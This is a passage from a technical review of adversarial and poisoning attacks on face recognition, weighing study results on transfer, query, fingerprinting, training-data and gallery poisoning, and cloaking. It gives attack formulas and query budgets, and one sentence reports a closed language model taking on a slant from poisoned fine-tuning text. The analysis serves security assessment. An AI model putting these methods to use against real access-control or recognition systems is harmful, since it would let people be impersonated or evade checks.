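The geometry of embeddings may explain this. An attacker who wants to avoid recognition can push their embedding away from its usual place in almost any direction, but one who wants to impersonate Ana has to push it towards hers. If embeddings of 512 numbers pointed in random directions, the cosine between two of them would have a standard deviation of 1/√512, or about 0.044. A cosine of 0.34, near the usual threshold for a match, would then be almost eight standard deviations above the average. A push in the wrong direction on the hidden model can therefore still hide the attacker, but it will hardly ever make them look like one particular person. So hidden weights should help protect a door like Ana's more than a camera that looks for wanted people.

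The protection against impersonation isn't dependable, though. Yang and colleagues prepared attacks on four public models and tried them on a Microsoft service. They report success rates of 76.7% for obfuscation and 65.0% for impersonation. They chose the service's threshold themselves, picking the value that gave the best accuracy on a standard set of photographs. A stricter threshold would have made impersonation harder.

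Tong and colleagues conclude that an attacker gains much more from knowing the architecture than from knowing the training data. In their most striking example, sticker attacks on FaceNet succeeded 92% of the time when the attacker knew the architecture and 1% of the time when the attacker knew the data. But their set-up probably exaggerates the difference.

The attacker who "knows nothing" trained surrogate models on other photographs of the same 100 people, so knowing the actual training data could add little. A real outsider might not know who is enrolled.

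The benefit in the third column may come partly from shared starting weights, not only from knowing the architecture. Tong and colleagues built each 100-person system by starting from a public extractor's weights and adding a new final layer. They probably built the surrogates in the same way. If so, a surrogate with the target's architecture started from the same weights as the target.

A second experiment in *FACESEC* avoids most of this problem. It used public extractors directly and compared their embeddings with a gallery, as Ana's door does. Attacks prepared on one version of FaceNet fooled another version, trained on different photographs, 94% of the time. Attacks prepared on one of three ArcFace networks, which had different depths but were trained on the same photographs, fooled the others only around 50% of the time. These results support the conclusion about architecture, at least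 for faint changes to the whole image, but the evidence relies heavily on one pair of FaceNet models.

Accessories also worked better for evading the gallery systems than for impersonating someone. At a threshold that wrongly accepted one stranger in 1,000, simulated glasses prepared without knowledge of the target hid the wearer from VGGFace, another older network, in 79% of attempts and from FaceNet in 54%. Impersonation with simulated accessories usually worked less than 10% of the time.

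Tong and colleagues also measured the benefit of ensembles. Their attacker had the training data but not the architecture, and made faint changes to the whole image. The average success rate over the five systems was 32% with a single surrogate, 43% with a single surrogate and momentum, and 79% with four surrogates and momentum. The single-surrogate figures come from the best surrogate for each target, which a real attacker would have to guess. Momentum and ensembles barely improved sticker attacks.

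An attacker who can choose whom to impersonate may do better than the table suggests. Tong and colleagues assigned each attacker a target regardless of resemblance, but someone who only wants to get into a building can look through the staff photographs for the closest match. The attacker may also get several attempts. Three independent attempts with a 16% chance each would give a 41% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.84³ ≈ 0.41). The real chance would be lower, because a hidden model that resists an attack from one surrogate is likely to resist similar attacks from others.

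### A ratio of black-box to white-box success

The attacks described so far add patterns to a photograph. Newer attacks edit the face itself, making it look slightly older or turning the head. Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *STYLEAT*, built one called BoundStyle using StyleGAN3, a network that generates realistic faces from lists of numbers. The attack finds the list that reproduces the attacker's photograph, then adjusts it in up to 30 steps until the face model no longer matches the result to the attacker's stored photograph, while keeping the total adjustment below a set limit. This takes about eight seconds per image on one graphics processor, compared with about 79 seconds for DiffPrivate, an earlier attack that uses a different kind of image generator.

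To compare how well the two attacks transfer, Shapira and colleagues divide the success rate on hidden models by the success rate on the surrogate. For surrogate i and N models in total, the score is

T_i = 1/(N − 1) · Σ_{j≠i} ASR_ij / ASR_ii

where ASR_ij is the success rate on model j of attacks prepared on model i. The overall score T is the average over all surrogates. A score of 1 would mean that the attacker lost nothing by lacking the hidden model's weights.

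Strictly, that holds only if the models are about equally vulnerable. The formula divides by the attacker's success on the surrogate, ASR_ii, but how much secrecy hinders the attacker depends on ASR_jj, the success the attacker would have had with the hidden model's weights. Shapira and colleagues' seven models had fairly similar white-box results, so the score should be a reasonable guide here. It would be misleading if the surrogate were much easier to fool than the target.

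They tested the attacks on 216 pairs of photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard collection, and 156 from VGG-Face. The table shows the results for the largest edits they allowed. The approximate black-box rate in the last column is the average white-box rate multiplied by the score.

| Attack and photographs | White-box success | Score T | Approximate black-box success |
|---|---|---|---|
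| BoundStyle, LFW | 54% | 0.76 | 41% |
| BoundStyle, VGG-Face | 63% | 0.86 | 54% |
| DiffPrivate, LFW | 65% | 0.43 | 28% |
| DiffPrivate, VGG-Face | 84% | 0.68 | 57% |

An attack with a low score can still do harm. On VGG-Face, DiffPrivate lost a larger share of its success than BoundStyle but started from a higher rate, and the two were about equally effective on hidden models. A buyer needs the black-box success rate to judge the risk, while the score is more useful for judging how much secrecy reduces the risk.

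Shapira and colleagues found that DiffPrivate adds faint pixel noise along with its visible edits, which may explain why it transfers less well than BoundStyle. Noise tuned to one network may have little effect on another, while ageing a face by ten years probably affects most of them. JPEG compression and similar filters weakened DiffPrivate considerably but barely affected BoundStyle. Transfer losses were largest between different kinds of architecture. On LFW, DiffPrivate fooled the one transformer among the seven models in 51% of white-box attempts, but attacks prepared on the other models, all convolutional networks, succeeded against it only 3% to 10% of the time. Running DiffPrivate for too many steps on its surrogate did not explain the poor transfer, since its score was highest at the largest number of steps they tried.

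Edits this large also fool people. In one study, 181 participants judged about 85% of unedited pairs correctly, but they recognised that two photographs showed the same person in only 33% of cases after BoundStyle's largest edits and 47% after DiffPrivate's. An attacker who changes a photograph that much gains little over uploading one of somebody else. Shapira and colleagues call these settings stress tests. After BoundStyle's smallest edits, people recognised 65% of the pairs, while the face models still matched about 93% on LFW and 81% on VGG-Face, even though the attacker had the models' weights.

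The scores may also overstate how well the attacks would work on a commercial model. All seven models came from FaceX-Zoo, a public toolbox, and three of them used the same small network, MobileFaceNet, with different training losses. Shapira and colleagues say the models' training data came from MS-Celeb-1M. The hidden models therefore had much in common with the surrogates. Scores might be much lower against a model that a supplier trained on its own photographs with its own architecture, but this would have to be tested.

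### Attacks that use the hidden model's answers

A query attack depends on how many answers the attacker can get and how much each reveals, not on finding a similar surrogate. For a service that returns scores, the simplest way to estimate a gradient for Ben's photograph took 75,264 queries per step. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called GaP that needed about 10,000 queries in total.

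GaP saves queries by not estimating the gradient. It builds a grey patch for the forehead out of blurred oval spots, each described by about six numbers, such as its position, size and darkness. In each round it tries a batch of random spots and keeps the one that lowers the similarity score most. A round takes about 32 queries, so 10,000 queries allow about 310 rounds. The patch has to be symmetrical, which halves the area to design.

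The restrictions also raised the attack's success rate. Patches that didn't have to be symmetrical succeeded against the queried ArcFace model in 65.4% of cases, and coloured patches in 70.1%, compared with 80.7% for the standard design. With a fixed number of queries, a wider choice of patterns can evidently make an attack less successful.

Kaznacheev and colleagues then tried the patch on models they had not queried. On LFW photographs, it defeated FaceNet in 86.4% of cases and SphereFace, another public model, in 98.9%. It is odd that an attack should work better on models it never queried than on the one it was built for. Their comparison patches explain some of this:

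| Patch on the forehead, LFW | ArcFace (queried) | FaceNet (not queried) | SphereFace (not queried) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rectangle | 2.3% | 15.9% | 29.4% |
| Another person's forehead | 5.7% | 68.2% | 58.1% |
| GaP | 80.7% | 86.4% | 98.9% |

Pasting on a stranger's forehead, which takes no queries and no surrogate, defeated FaceNet about two-thirds of the time. The 10,000 queries therefore added only 18 percentage points on FaceNet, compared with 75 on ArcFace. These experiments often use FaceNet as the "unseen model", and high success rates against it may be due more to FaceNet's weakness than to transfer. The SphereFace result is better evidence of transfer, since the patch's success rate was about 41 points higher than the forehead's.

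The patch also worked when printed and worn by ten people walking towards a camera, indoors and outdoors. ArcFace misidentified them in 63% to 72% of video frames, depending on the lighting and the photographs in the gallery, and FaceNet in 92% to 99%. This makes GaP more worrying than attacks that require exact control over every pixel, but GaP is an obfuscation attack. By the geometric argument above, a patch that made the wearer look like Ana should be much harder to find and transfer.

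The rate limits of commercial services would do little more than inconvenience an attacker who has a paid account and needs 10,000 queries. Kaznacheev and colleagues describe the limits as tight, but at the rates they quote, that many queries would take over eight hours on Microsoft's free tier (20 a minute), about 17 minutes on its paid tier (ten a second) and less than an hour on the Chinese service Face++ (about three a second). A supplier would do better to look for accounts that submit thousands of nearly identical faces.

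GaP wouldn't work on a system that returns only decisions, because hardly any single spot would change the answer. An attacker could instead measure how far each pattern is from the decision boundary by strengthening or weakening the pattern until the answer changes. Finding that point to within one part in a hundred takes about seven decisions, because each one halves the range and 2⁷ = 128. Testing as many patterns as GaP does would take roughly 70,000 decisions, or about two hours at ten a second. This is a rough estimate for one simple method, and assumes that every pattern crosses the boundary at some strength.

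GaP's tests on FaceNet and SphereFace show that attackers can combine transfer with queries. An attacker can run the 10,000 queries on a model that nobody is monitoring, then present the finished patch to the real target once. Similarly, Tong and colleagues used transfer attacks throughout FACESEC because they considered an attack prepared entirely offline more practical than one that needs many online probes.

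### When the hidden model is built on public weights

A supplier that keeps its weights secret may not have trained all of them. Training a face extractor takes millions of photographs, so the supplier may instead start with a public extractor and either use it unchanged or train it a little further. Researchers call the public extractor the teacher model and the product built on it the student model. An attacker who works out which teacher the supplier used may be able to download most of the hidden weights.

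Chen, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning*, developed a way to do this that needs only the student's final answer for each image. The attacker begins with a list of candidate teachers from public collections. For each candidate, they take an ordinary image x and compute a second image x′, starting from a blank one, which produces nearly the same features in that candidate:

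F(x′) ≈ F(x)

Here F is the part of the candidate that the student may have copied. If the student did copy it, then everything after F receives nearly the same input for both images and will usually give them the same label. If the student uses a different extractor, the two images have no particular reason to get the same label. The attacker submits N such pairs for each candidate and calculates the share that match:

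P_match = (pairs with matching labels) / N

The candidate with the highest share is the likely teacher. If no share reaches a threshold set in advance, the attacker concludes that the teacher isn't on the list or that the supplier trained the model from scratch.

Chen and colleagues report high accuracy with few queries, even when the attacker knows nothing about the student's training data and starts from unrelated images or random noise. The method also works when the supplier has trained the copied layers a little further. An earlier fingerprinting method by Wang and colleagues required the student's confidence in each label, which many services hide or make less precise.

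A few dozen queries could plausibly be enough to identify the teacher. Suppose pairs made for the right teacher match 80% of the time and pairs made for a wrong one match 20% of the time. With 20 pairs, or 40 queries, the right teacher would produce 16 matches on average and a wrong one 4. A wrong candidate would reach ten matches only about three times in a thousand. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why choosing from a short list of public models takes far fewer queries than learning millions of unknown weights. Preparing the images takes a lot of computation, up to 30,000 steps each, but the attacker does this offline and can reuse them against any other product.

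The method suits a system that sorts images among many labels, like the 100-person systems in FACESEC. It would fail at Ana's door if the attacker could only submit images of strangers and objects, because the door would reject both images in every pair and every candidate would appear to match perfectly. The attacker could avoid this problem if the system returned similarity scores. Anyone with a public extractor can compute its scores for a few pairs of photographs and compare them with the service's. Differences in cropping would make the comparison less exact, but a service built on an unmodified public model would probably still be identifiable.

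Fingerprinting also has legitimate uses. Chen and colleagues propose it as a way for model owners to detect unauthorised use, which would interest a supplier like InsightFace, whose free weights are for non-commercial research only. A buyer could use it to check whether a supposedly proprietary product is a renamed public model or inherits a known flaw from its teacher model.

What does the attacker gain from the answer? If the supplier uses the public extractor unchanged, the attacker has white-box access to the part that matters most, and secrecy protects only the threshold, the gallery and anything the supplier added. If the supplier has trained it further, the result depends on how. Shapira and colleagues tested a favourable case for the supplier. They took RepVGG, one of their seven public models, and trained it further to resist edited faces. They then compared three DiffPrivate attacks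 on LFW photographs, all at the largest edits:

| Model under attack | Weights the attacker has | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Public model | Public | 62% |
| Retrained model | Retrained | 50% |
| Retrained model | Public only | 11% |

The retraining helped only modestly against an attacker who had the new weights. It helped about 39 percentage points more when those weights were secret, even though the attacker knew which public model they came from. But the attacker in the last row didn't try to adapt. An attacker who suspected this defence could retrain a copy of the public model in the same way and use it as the surrogate. That retraining took Shapira and colleagues about four days on eight graphics processors, after some preparation. They didn't test how well such an attack would work. The result also doesn't apply to suppliers who retrain a public model only for accuracy. Chen and colleagues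 cite earlier work in which further training of this kind made models more vulnerable to transfer attacks.

An attacker who has the right weights may still not know how the system crops faces. Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) isolated this uncertainty in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*. Their attacker had the weights of the target's ArcFace model but didn't know which of seven public face detectors the system used. The researchers altered 3,000 celebrity photographs with three obfuscation attacks.

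The attacks succeeded at least 99% of the time when the attacker and the system used the same face detector. With different detectors, the success rate fell to as low as 22%, though switching among three detectors that crop faces in much the same way made almost no difference. How the cropped image was resized also had little effect.

Even the right detector may draw a slightly different box on an altered photograph than on the original. This weakened one attack, raising the average cosine with the original photograph from −0.58 to −0.30. A laboratory test that crops the face once and then attacks the crop misses this effect and so overstates what an attacker with the weights could do to a complete system.

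A secret detector is still a weak defence, because an attacker can prepare for all the common ones. Croft and colleagues designed attacks to work across several detectors and resizing methods at once. Against the most resistant system, which used a detector from the software library OpenCV, this raised the success rate of one attack from 66% to 90%. Their results also suggest that an attacker could simply prepare with the OpenCV detector. Attacks prepared this way succeeded at least 90% of the time against systems using any of the other six detectors, so a wrong guess would have lowered the success rate by at most ten percentage points.

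## Laboratory poisoning of training data for an unknown model

A data poisoner alters a picture before somebody else uses it for training or enrolment. They can then face the camera undisguised, without a patterned forehead patch that a guard might notice. But the poisoner has to predict how the model will respond to the altered picture. Some kinds of poisoning need the extractor's weights for this, while others hardly need a model at all.

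Suppose Ben has joined Ana's company. The company keeps the weights of its purchased extractor frozen and trains a small classifier on the embeddings to tell its employees apart. Only Ana may enter the server room. Ben wants the classifier to label one particular photograph of him as Ana.

### Feature collision

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, introduced a method called feature collision, which makes an image that looks like one thing but has the embedding of another. Ben would start with an ordinary photograph of Ana, b, and his own target photograph, t. He would then look for the image p that solves

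p = argmin_x ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here f is the extractor, and argmin_x means the image x that makes the sum smallest. The first term is small when the embedding of x is close to that of Ben's photograph, and the second is small when the pixels of x are close to those of Ana's photograph. β sets the balance between the two terms.

Whoever labels the training data sees a picture of Ana and correctly labels it "Ana", so Ben doesn't need to control the labels. Researchers call this a clean-label attack. The image's embedding is about the same as that of Ben's photograph, so a classifier that learns to label the image "Ana" will usually label Ben's photograph "Ana" too.

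The method finds p by alternating two steps. The first changes the image slightly to bring its embedding closer to the target's, and the second moves the pixels part of the way back towards the original. The first step uses the gradient of f, so the attacker needs the extractor's weights. Shafahi and colleagues assumed that the attacker has these weights but knows nothing about the buyer's training data. They considered this assumption reasonable because many companies build on the same few published networks.

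An attacker who had the extractor's weights needed only one poisoned image. Shafahi and colleagues trained a classifier to separate dogs from fish, using 900 photographs of each and a public extractor. They repeated the attack on 1,099 different targets, and it worked every time. The classifier's overall accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the attack. However, the conditions favoured the attacker, because the classifier had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 training images, so it could fit every image, however odd.

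The attack was harder when Shafahi and colleagues retrained the whole network. The early layers adapted, moving the poison's embedding back among those of the class it visibly belonged to, and the target kept its correct label. The researchers then needed about 50 poisons, each with a faint overlay of the target image, to reach success rates of up to 60%.

### When the hidden extractor differs

If Ben has to prepare the poison on a public extractor, the hidden extractor may give it a different embedding. In this invented example, each embedding has two numbers, and both extractors handle unaltered photographs the same way.

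| | Public extractor | Hidden extractor |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's ordinary photographs | near (0, 0) | near (0, 0) |
| Ben's ordinary photographs | near (8, 0) | near (8, 0) |
| Ben's target photograph | (5, 0) | (5, 0) |
| Poison, labelled "Ana" | (5, 0) | (1, 2) |
| Classifier's vertical dividing line | has to move right of 5 | can stay at 4 |
| Label of the target | Ana | Ben |

Without the poison, the classifier's line is at 4, halfway between the two people, and the target falls on Ben's side. Ben's pixel changes move the poison five units to the right in the public extractor, so the line has to move past both the poison and the target. In the hidden extractor, the same changes move the poison by only (1, 2), because that network responds to different details. The poison is already on Ana's side there, so the line doesn't have to move.

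An attack called convex polytope, by Zhu and colleagues, tries to survive this change by surrounding the target with several poisons. In two dimensions, three poisons form a triangle. A linear classifier that labels all three corners "Ana" has to label every point inside the triangle "Ana" as well. The poisons therefore don't need to land exactly on the target in the hidden extractor, as long as it stays inside the shape they form. To improve the odds, the attacker designs k poisons p_1 to p_k on m surrogate extractors at once, by making this quantity as small as possible:

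(1/2m) Σ_i ‖ f_i(t) − Σ_j c_ij f_i(p_j) ‖² / ‖f_i(t)‖²

For each surrogate f_i, the coefficients c_ij are at least zero and add up to 1. The inner sum is then a weighted average of the poisons' embeddings, so it lies inside the shape or on its boundary. The attack also limits how much each poison's pixels may change.

Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Bullseye Polytope* that this formula gives the attacker no reason to move the target further in once it has reached the edge. For example, poisons at (4, 0), (6, 0) and (5, −3) satisfy it perfectly for a target at (5, 0), on the top edge of their triangle. If the hidden extractor puts the target half a unit higher relative to the poisons, at (5, 0.5), the target falls outside the triangle and the guarantee no longer applies.

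Aghakhani and colleagues' own attack, Bullseye Polytope, makes all the coefficients equal, so the target is the average of the poisons. Poisons at (4, −1), (6, −1) and (5, 2) average to (5, 0), and the triangle they form still contains (5, 0.5). Fixing the coefficients also removes the slowest part of the computation. In their tests, 4,000 steps took 47 minutes instead of nearly 17 hours.

Bullseye Polytope tested an attack that used 18 surrogate models to prepare poisoned images and put five of these images among 500 training images. Across all 90 pairings of ten kinds of object, a version of the attack succeeded 41% of the time, averaged over eight extractors that the attacker didn't have. However, six of the eight shared an architecture with a surrogate, and all eight had the same training images as the surrogates. In another test, where the surrogates and the hidden extractors had no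 training images in common, success was only 20% to 25%, and the attack was hardly better than its predecessor. A supplier that trains on private photographs is closer to this second case.

### The 2021 benchmark

These attacks were hard to compare because each research group tested under different conditions. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) compared five of them on frozen extractors under the same conditions. The attacker had the weights of one extractor and used them to prepare all the poisons. The researchers then trained separate classifiers on that extractor and on two others with different architectures that the attacker had never seen. They ran 100 trials of each attack with randomly chosen targets and let the attacker change each colour value in a poison by at most 8 levels out of 255.

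One set of tests used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles in ten classes. The training set had 2,500 images, 25 of them poisoned. The other tests used TinyImageNet, which has more classes, and allowed 250 poisoned images. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over the two unseen extractors where applicable.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, known extractor | CIFAR-10, unseen extractors | TinyImageNet, known extractor | TinyImageNet, unseen extractors |
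|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22 | 7 | 49 | 2 |
| Convex polytope | 33 | 7 | 14 | 1 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85 | 8.5 | 100 | 10.5 |
| Clean-label backdoor | 5 | 6.5 | 3 | 1 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10 | 9.5 | 3 | 0.5 |

These figures come from the paper's main results. Its appendix gives the same CIFAR-10 figures for Bullseye Polytope but lower ones for the other four attacks, such as 16% and 3.5% for feature collision.

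Bullseye Polytope lost about nine-tenths of its success on unseen extractors in both sets of tests. The standard error on the lower figures was two or three percentage points, so the drop is too large to be due to chance. The two backdoor attacks keep the training labels correct and try to make any image with a small added patch fall into a chosen class. On CIFAR-10 they rarely worked with or without the right weights, so their results were about the same in both cases. One of them, the clean-label backdoor, was meant for networks trained from scratch.

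Chance may explain some of the single-digit success rates. The CIFAR-10 classifiers mislabelled 20% to 25% of test images without any poisoning. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, the classifiers would already give 2% to 3% of random targets the label the attacker wanted.

The benchmark probably understates how much secrecy protects a real supplier in one respect, because all the CIFAR-10 extractors had the same training data and the attacker was missing only the architecture and the particular weights. The attacker also had a generous number of poisons, equal to a tenth of the images in the altered class. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for the ten CIFAR-10 classes and found that the website with the most pictures for each class supplied only 5 to 14 of the first 100 results.

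In another respect the benchmark favours the supplier, because the attacker prepared the poisons on a single extractor. Schwarzschild and colleagues also tried preparing them on several architectures at once. These are the results for feature collision on CIFAR-10, again in per cent:

| Poisons among 2,500 images | Prepared on one, tested on known | Prepared on one, tested on unseen | Prepared on several, tested on known | Prepared on several, tested on unseen |
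|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23 | 7 | 17 | 19.5 |
| 100 | 59 | 5 | 40 | 33 |
| 250 | 93 | 17 | 79 | 69 |

With 250 poisons, preparing them on several architectures raised success on unseen extractors from 17% to 69%. That is a large number of poisons, equal to the number of images in each class. Schwarzschild and colleagues don't name the architectures they used to prepare the poisons, so these may have included the ones they counted as unseen. If so, 69% is too high an estimate for an attacker facing an unfamiliar architecture. Still, hidden weights seem to protect a buyer much less than the first table suggests when the attacker has several surrogates and many poisons.

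The training method also matters. Feature collision succeeded in 92% of trials when Schwarzschild and colleagues reproduced its original conditions, but in only 51% when they trained the victim more conventionally, with a standard optimiser and randomly cropped and flipped images. When they mirrored the target photograph after preparing the poisons, success fell to 7%. This is a serious obstacle for Ben, because a door camera never takes the same picture twice. Aghakhani and colleagues partly overcame it by aiming at the average embedding of several photographs of the same object. In tests with rotating cars, using five photographs instead of one raised success on unseen angles by 16 percentage points, to about 50%.

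### Models that don't exist yet

A supplier training a network from scratch has no trained weights to hide when the attacker prepares the poison. The attacker can only train a surrogate in a similar way and hope that the supplier's network develops similarly. Witches' Brew, a gradient-matching attack designed for this situation, alters correctly labelled images so that training on them pushes the weights in roughly the same direction as training on the mislabelled target would.

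In Schwarzschild and colleagues' tests, the attacker had a ResNet-18 model and altered 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. The Witches' Brew attack succeeded in 45% of trials when the new network trained on these images was also a ResNet-18, 25% when it was a MobileNetV2 and 8% when it was a VGG11. So the attack can work on weights that nobody has seen, but keeping the architecture secret reduces its success considerably. Bullseye Polytope, though not designed for this use, succeeded in 44% of only 25 trials on TinyImageNet, where the victim's network had the same architecture as the attacker's.

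An average success rate can hide large differences between targets. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used gradient matching to try to make a model assign each of 100 aeroplane pictures to each of the nine wrong classes, with eight trials for each combination of picture and class. The average success rate was 79%, but the attack succeeded in every trial for 59% of the combinations and in fewer than 40% of trials for 17%.

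The researchers suspected that pictures a model learns easily would be harder to attack. To test this, they trained clean models from 100 random starting points and recorded how often each picture was labelled correctly over 40 rounds of training. Attacks succeeded 47% of the time on the 50 aeroplanes labelled correctly most often, and 94% of the time on the 50 labelled correctly least often. For dogs, the gap was small when the attacker could poison 1% of the training data, but at 0.1% attacks succeeded 66% of the time on the easy targets and 26% on the hard ones. On TinyImageNet, the ranking didn't reliably predict which pictures were easy to attack, possibly because each class had few images.

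Xu and colleagues tested an attacker who knew the training data, the architecture and the training method. For attackers who have to use surrogates, they cite the 2021 benchmark's finding that performance drops severely, but do not measure the drop themselves. It is therefore unknown whether the same pictures are easy targets for an attacker who knows less. If they are, an attacker who can choose among hundreds of employees might do much better than the benchmark's average of 8.5%.

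### Poisoning without a surrogate

The attacks so far keep every label correct and make changes that people might overlook. An attacker who can also change labels can use a simpler method. They put the same visible mark, such as a small patch in one corner, on a few training images and relabel them all as one chosen class. A network trained on these images will often learn that the mark indicates that class. The attacker doesn't need to know how the model's embedding space is arranged, because almost any image network can learn to recognise a repeated pattern.

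*Diversity Matters* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how few poisoned images an attacker needs to create a backdoor. The attacker knew the training data but nothing about the victim model's architecture, weights or training method. Relabelling 20 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, or 0.04%, produced a backdoor that worked on 98.3% of marked test images. The model's accuracy on ordinary images was about the same as without the attack.

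They used a public extractor to choose the 20 images. They grouped the embeddings of all eligible images into 20 clusters and took the image nearest the centre of each, so that the marked images covered a wide variety of objects. The selection took 21 seconds. The backdoor worked between 95.5% and 98.3% of the time, depending on which of five public extractors they used. It worked 81.2% of the time when the images were chosen at random, so most of its success did not require an extractor.

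The backdoor also worked on 89.7% to 99.2% of marked images across four victim architectures, and changing the training method lowered the rate to 86.3% at worst. Bullseye Polytope succeeded in only 8.5% of trials on unseen extractors, even though the attacker could alter 1% of the training images. However, the relabelling attacker has to control labels, and someone who inspects the 20 images would see both the marks and the wrong labels. Yang and colleagues tested objects, not faces. Face training sets may be exposed to this kind of attack if the supplier takes names from the web pages where it finds the photographs, because whoever posts a picture then also supplies its label.

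Hidden weights do not prevent the poisoning of closed language models either. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on subtly slanted text written by a different company's model, and GPT-4.1 took on the slant.

### Which secrets matter to a poisoner?

Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, separated the effects of different limits on a poisoner. FAIL stands for features, algorithms, instances (the training examples) and leverage. The first three cover the attacker's knowledge, much as in Demontis and colleagues' scheme, and leverage is how much of the input the attacker can change. Their clean-label attack, StingRay, alters images that already have the desired label so that they resemble the target in one of the network's inner layers. They tried it on 100 CIFAR-10 targets under each set of limits.

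| Limit on the attacker | Success against the victim's model |
|---|---|
| None (white-box) | 70% |
| Could not see the edges of the images | 63% or 71%, depending on the crop |
| Did not know the architecture | 65% or 67%, depending on the surrogate |
| Lacked some of the training data | 62% to 69% |
| Could change only 25% of each image | 70% |
| Could change only 50% of each image | 71% |
| Could change only 75% of each image | 78% |

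Surprisingly, several of the limited attackers did as well as the white-box attacker, or better. Suciu and colleagues suggest that an attacker who can change fewer pixels makes less conspicuous poisons, which may work better together. But the gap between 70% and 78% may be chance, since it is only about 1.3 standard errors if we treat the two sets of 100 trials as independent. This attacker had less control over the images but no less knowledge of the model. The rows about architecture are more relevant to hidden weights, and they show a loss of only three to five percentage points.

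Secrecy mattered little here but a lot in the 2021 benchmark, probably in part because StingRay's attacker had much more influence over training. The victim updated an already trained network in batches of 32 images, and the attacker supplied at least four images in each batch and sometimes all 32. Shafahi and colleagues criticised this assumption as possibly unrealistic. Suciu and colleagues also made the attacker's task easier by aiming for the class that the attacker's own model ranked second most likely for each target. Someone who can submit only a few photographs to a large training set is in a position closer to that of the benchmark's attacker.

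Even with that influence, attackers who lacked the victim's model misjudged how often their attacks would work. Using one surrogate with fewer layers than the victim's network, they estimated that 83% would work, but only 65% did.

Hiding features was far more effective in Suciu and colleagues' tests on software that detects malicious Android apps. StingRay succeeded half the time when the attacker knew every feature the detector used, 12% of the time when the attacker knew 60% of them, and 3% of the time when the attacker knew 20%. If Ana's company trains its own classifier on embeddings from a secret extractor, those embeddings are hidden features too. But the comparison is loose, because Ben can compute similar embeddings with a public extractor, whereas the attacker in the malware test had no substitute for the missing features.

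### What is left to poison in a purchased face model

A company that buys a finished extractor and keeps it frozen can't be harmed by new poison in the supplier's training data until it installs an update. Any backdoor that the supplier or an earlier poisoner already planted remains. If the company also compares embeddings directly instead of training a classifier, the gallery is the only remaining place for new poison.

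Suppose Ben gets a doctored photograph of Ana into her gallery entry. It looks like Ana to a person, but its embedding is close to Ben's, and the door then opens for him under her name. The cosine between two embeddings doesn't depend on which one belongs to the stored picture, so bringing Ana's photograph closer to Ben's is about as hard as bringing Ben's closer to Ana's, as in impersonation by evasion. Transfer should therefore be about as unreliable as it was for impersonation in FACESEC. But one success lets Ben in every day without a disguise until someone replaces the picture.

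He also has to avoid locking Ana out, because she would complain and the company might enrol her again. The embeddings of two unrelated faces are usually almost at right angles, so a stored embedding halfway between them would be about 45 degrees from each, a cosine of 0.71. With City Sentinel's threshold of 0.35, the door would accept both people, while Drishti's threshold of 0.72 would narrowly reject both. A strict threshold makes it hard for two strangers to share one stored picture. This protection fails if the gallery keeps several pictures of each person and accepts a match with any of them, because Ana's other pictures would still let her in.

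*Light Can Hack Your Face! Black-box Backdoor Attack on Face Recognition Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to poison a gallery without targeting a particular place in the embedding space. The attacker controls the lighting in the room where the victim enrols, so that the camera records a pattern people there don't notice. Later, the attacker faces the camera under the same lighting. The shared pattern brings the embeddings of the two pictures closer together, much as a repeated mark links relabelled training images. In ordinary light, the system still recognises the victim.

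The attacker doesn't need the model's weights, architecture or training data, and learns only whether the system accepts or rejects a face. Li and colleagues chose the lighting pattern using SphereFace and report that it also worked on services from Baidu and Clarify. With at most three attempts, the attack succeeded up to 88% of the time in simulation and up to 40% with real lights and phone cameras.

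These results are best cases. Access is a bigger obstacle to the attack than computation, because the attacker has to control the lighting both when the victim enrols and during recognition. For the frozen models, Li and colleagues set the threshold to wrongly accept one comparison in 1,000, and a stricter threshold would make the attack harder.

Retraining gives a poisoner more opportunities. Li and colleagues also tested a system that retrains its classifier when new people enrol, using 20 poisoned photographs of each victim. A company that trains a classifier on a frozen extractor, as in Ben's first plan, is open to feature collision and its successors, though these attacks are difficult when the extractor is unknown. If the company also retrains the extractor, the attacker has to allow for changes in the embedding space. If the supplier trains its next version on customers' photographs,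 a picture submitted at one company's door could affect every other customer. People who alter their own photographs with tools such as Fawkes and LowKey also rely on the operator using pictures it didn't take.

A buyer can remove some of these opportunities by taking the enrolment photographs itself instead of accepting uploaded files. Ben then couldn't set individual pixels, which feature collision requires. That wouldn't stop the lighting attack, so the buyer would also need to control the room, or enrol each person in two places and check that the pictures match.

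## Altering one's own photos to mislead face recognition

Suppose Ana posts photos under her own name, and a company she has never dealt with copies them into the gallery of a face search service. Ben takes her picture in the street, submits it to the service and gets her name. To prevent this, Ana can use a technique researchers call cloaking, which alters her photos before she posts them so that the company stores misleading embeddings of her face.

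In cloaking, the poisoner is a private person, and the hidden weights belong to the company she wants to avoid. Ana can alter only the photos she posts, not Ben's, and she has to prepare her changes on a surrogate model because she can't see the company's weights. The FACESEC results suggest that her task is still easier than getting Ben through the office door, because she doesn't need to look like anyone in particular.

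### How Fawkes and LowKey alter a photograph

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, pair each of the user's photographs, x, with a photograph t of someone whose embeddings are very different. They then look for the change δ that solves

min_δ ‖f(x + δ) − f(t)‖, subject to v(δ) < ρ

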